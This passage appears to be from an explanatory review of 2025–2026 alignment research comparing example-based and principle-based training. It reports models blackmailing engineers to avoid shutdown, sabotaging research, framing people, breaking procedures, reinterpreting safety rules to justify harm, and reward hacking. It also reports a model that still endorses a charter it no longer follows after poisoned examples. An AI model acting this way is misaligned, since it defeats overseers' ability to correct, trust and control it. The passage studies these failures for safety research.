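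In 264 further scenarios, however, reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, less likely to prevent harm. Following a written approval procedure in these scenarios would let someone come to harm, and the model could prevent this only by openly breaking the procedure, with nothing to gain for itself. It broke the procedure in 54% of the usable cases when it answered immediately, and in 25% when it reasoned first. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of these scenarios and chose to break the procedure in nine.

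This is nearly the opposite of the failure the Delphi team had in mind. The model could apply the rule well, and reasoning about the rule made it more likely to comply where a thoughtful person might make an exception. A developer might still prefer this behaviour, since an AI that breaks procedures whenever it calculates that breaking them would be better could do a lot of damage when it is wrong.

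### Examples that include reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional workplace scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its models. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average over three tests that gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

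Kutasov and colleagues first tried a fairly pure form of the example-based approach. They generated scenarios much like the tests, collected Claude's responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it resisted the temptation. Training on these cut the rate only to 15%.

They then changed how Claude wrote the responses by temporarily instructing it to think about the role of AI, oppose deception, work openly within the rules, and leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training, so the training data contained only the situations and the responses. The responses still made the correct decisions but now discussed the reasons more. This brought the rate down to about 3%.

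The best training data looked much less like the tests. In these conversations a user had a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude advised the user on what to do. To produce them, the researchers:

1. divided the constitution into sections;
2. generated difficult situations in which a user asks for help, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content;
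3. had Claude draft each user's message;
4. had Claude improve the message;
5. generated a first answer, with an instruction to follow the constitution;
6. had Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Right conduct in test-like scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
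| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers (step 6) | Not given | 19% |

Training on the advice matched the results of the largest test-like set with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also seems to have learned something broader, since it had the best overall misconduct score in a wider assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

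Reasons probably help because they narrow down what an example can mean. In the first set of responses, Claude often did its assigned task without taking the chance to misbehave. That fits both "act ethically" and "concentrate on the task". A response that explains why falsifying a record would betray people's trust fits "act ethically" much better.

Every row of training data in the table consists of concrete scenarios, so the study does not show that principles work better than examples. The best scenarios included the reasoning that connects a situation to a verdict, which Delphi's labels had left out. Claude Sonnet 4 itself wrote that reasoning, guided by the constitution. The model misbehaved in more than a fifth of its tests, but when given the right passage of the constitution, it could write advice good enough to train the fault almost entirely out of a copy of itself. This is hard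 to reconcile with the idea that machines cannot apply principles. It also shows that a model that can apply a principle on request will not necessarily act on it.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The temporary instruction also told Claude what to value, so the better responses may have differed in what they recommended as well as in how fully they explained it. The unrewritten advice presumably contained reasons too, since advice on a dilemma usually does, but it left the rate at 19%, so the quality of the reasons seems to matter much more than whether any are given.

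Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, written to show the characters' thinking. In one experiment, the documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

They don't claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Their experiments used mainly Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, they can't fully explain why the methods work, and their tests cover a limited set of situations. Those tests are also becoming less informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that four recent models from three companies took no harmful action in two similar published scenarios. There were only a few runs of each, and the models' developers have had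 plenty of time to train against these public scenarios.

### Scoring the model's own answers

Scenarios can also be used without demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI scored a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. A language model wrote realistic conversations, each based on a description of a trait, such as truthfulness or fairness, and a field, such as law or education. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

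These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training, but only on standard material. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests built for other purposes, and the improvement was significant on 30 of them. It did significantly worse on 3. When the added conversations were all about health, the model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming tasks.

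So scenarios can teach a model something that carries over to quite different situations, even when nobody writes out the reasoning for it to imitate. The scoring still relied on the principles, because somebody or something had to decide what truthfulness or fairness required in each conversation.

### One set of examples, two values

Developers can also teach a model the reasons before training it on examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification. Three of the five researchers also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two studies are not independent.

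In their simplest experiment, a model trains on conversations in which it prefers cream cheese to Brie and expresses similar preferences. Someone with these tastes might like things that are cheap and easy to find, might like American things, or might have no wider values at all, and the conversations fit all three explanations.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer affordable things in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents generalized the values less well.

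In the example of the two lies, a reason attached to the label could rule out the conclusion that "lies to friends are fine". The cheese experiment shows that a reason can rule out a wrong generalization even when the examples don't include it, as long as the model was trained on that reason earlier.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agents facing replacement, in tests like Anthropic's. The specification they used explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that its ends justify its means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations, but in the tests the model acted as a company's email agent.

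| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning, based on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Training on both documents and examples worked far better than training on either alone. The documents also reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about 10 to 60, depending on the model and whether the examples included reasoning.

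The specification directly addressed the fault that the tests measured, so these results are weaker evidence about moral judgement in general than Anthropic's results with advice on unrelated dilemmas. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen3, given enough examples with reasoning, reached a misconduct rate near zero without the documents. The method may therefore add little for developers who do a lot of reasoning training, and harder tests would be needed to find out.

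### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Anthropic argues for explaining rules partly because it expects a model that has learned why a rule exists to work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't mention. Someone who favours rules could answer that explanations are vague, and that more detailed rules would cover more situations.

Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the training data for all three contained the same number of tokens.

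Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. They differed more clearly in how well they prevented what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

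This is Badea and Artus's problem of interpretation in a form that researchers can measure. Each subrule rules out one unwanted reading, while an explanation gives reason to reject a whole group of them. The results of the two remedies are too close to tell apart for Qwen3, but the difference is large for Qwen2.5.

A later study found no such advantage. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on three constitutions that shared five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, another said only that the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of them from the fifth, a commitment to America's interests. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking some of the rules. The reasons given made little difference to how much the models misbehaved or how often they argued that a rule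 did not apply.

The two findings can both be right. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning supported the rules, whereas Khursheed and colleagues deliberately trained against them. Explanations may help a model interpret a rule without stopping it from learning to break the rule when training rewards that. Khursheed and colleagues' explanations were also odd. The constitution justified avoiding harm by appealing to the world's trust in American AI, which gives no reason to avoid a harm that nobody would ever hear about. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed modest differences.

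### When the examples disagree with the documents

Outside the two May studies, training on documents has had mixed results. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well, and another copy on documents in which they behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the two copies still differed on questions close to the documents, but not consistently on more realistic tests. The copy trained on bad behaviour even did better in one test of good conduct, though the other copy did better on blackmail, which agrees with Anthropic's result. OpenAI used no safety training after the documents, so it did not test the combination that worked for Li and colleagues.

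Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a combination of rules and examples. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work and never mentions price, or choose the cheapest crews. They trained a model on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 assignments that fit both policies. When the two policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

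The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that broke the charter by assigning the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The model had learned the rule that best fitted its examples, even though the result looks like a collapse. Choosing the cheapest crew fitted all 8,192 examples, while following the charter fitted 98%. More worryingly for developers, the model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so anyone who checked its values by asking about them would have missed the change.

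Some of the charter's clauses appeared in the documents but never determined the outcome of an example. The documents raised one model's rate of following these clauses from 19% to 53% and another's from 26% to 37%, whereas the models fully learned the clauses that the examples demonstrated. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of the clauses that appeared only there with general descriptions, which shows that the documents also taught partly through examples.

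Baines and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that documents can steer what a model learns from later examples, but found in their tests that the effect depended on clean examples. A company collecting training data on a vast scale can't easily guarantee that even 98% of it agrees with the company's principles. The evidence from Baines and colleagues comes mainly from one simple invented task, mostly with a single run of each version, and they expect AI companies to have more effective methods than theirs.

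Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar split between what a model says and what it learns. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as making a faulty program pass its tests. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to prevent this wider misbehaviour when the models later learned to hack. The models did describe reward hacking more favourably, but they still misbehaved broadly after learning to do it. Presenting reward hacking as acceptable while the models were learning to do it did prevent the wider misbehaviour.
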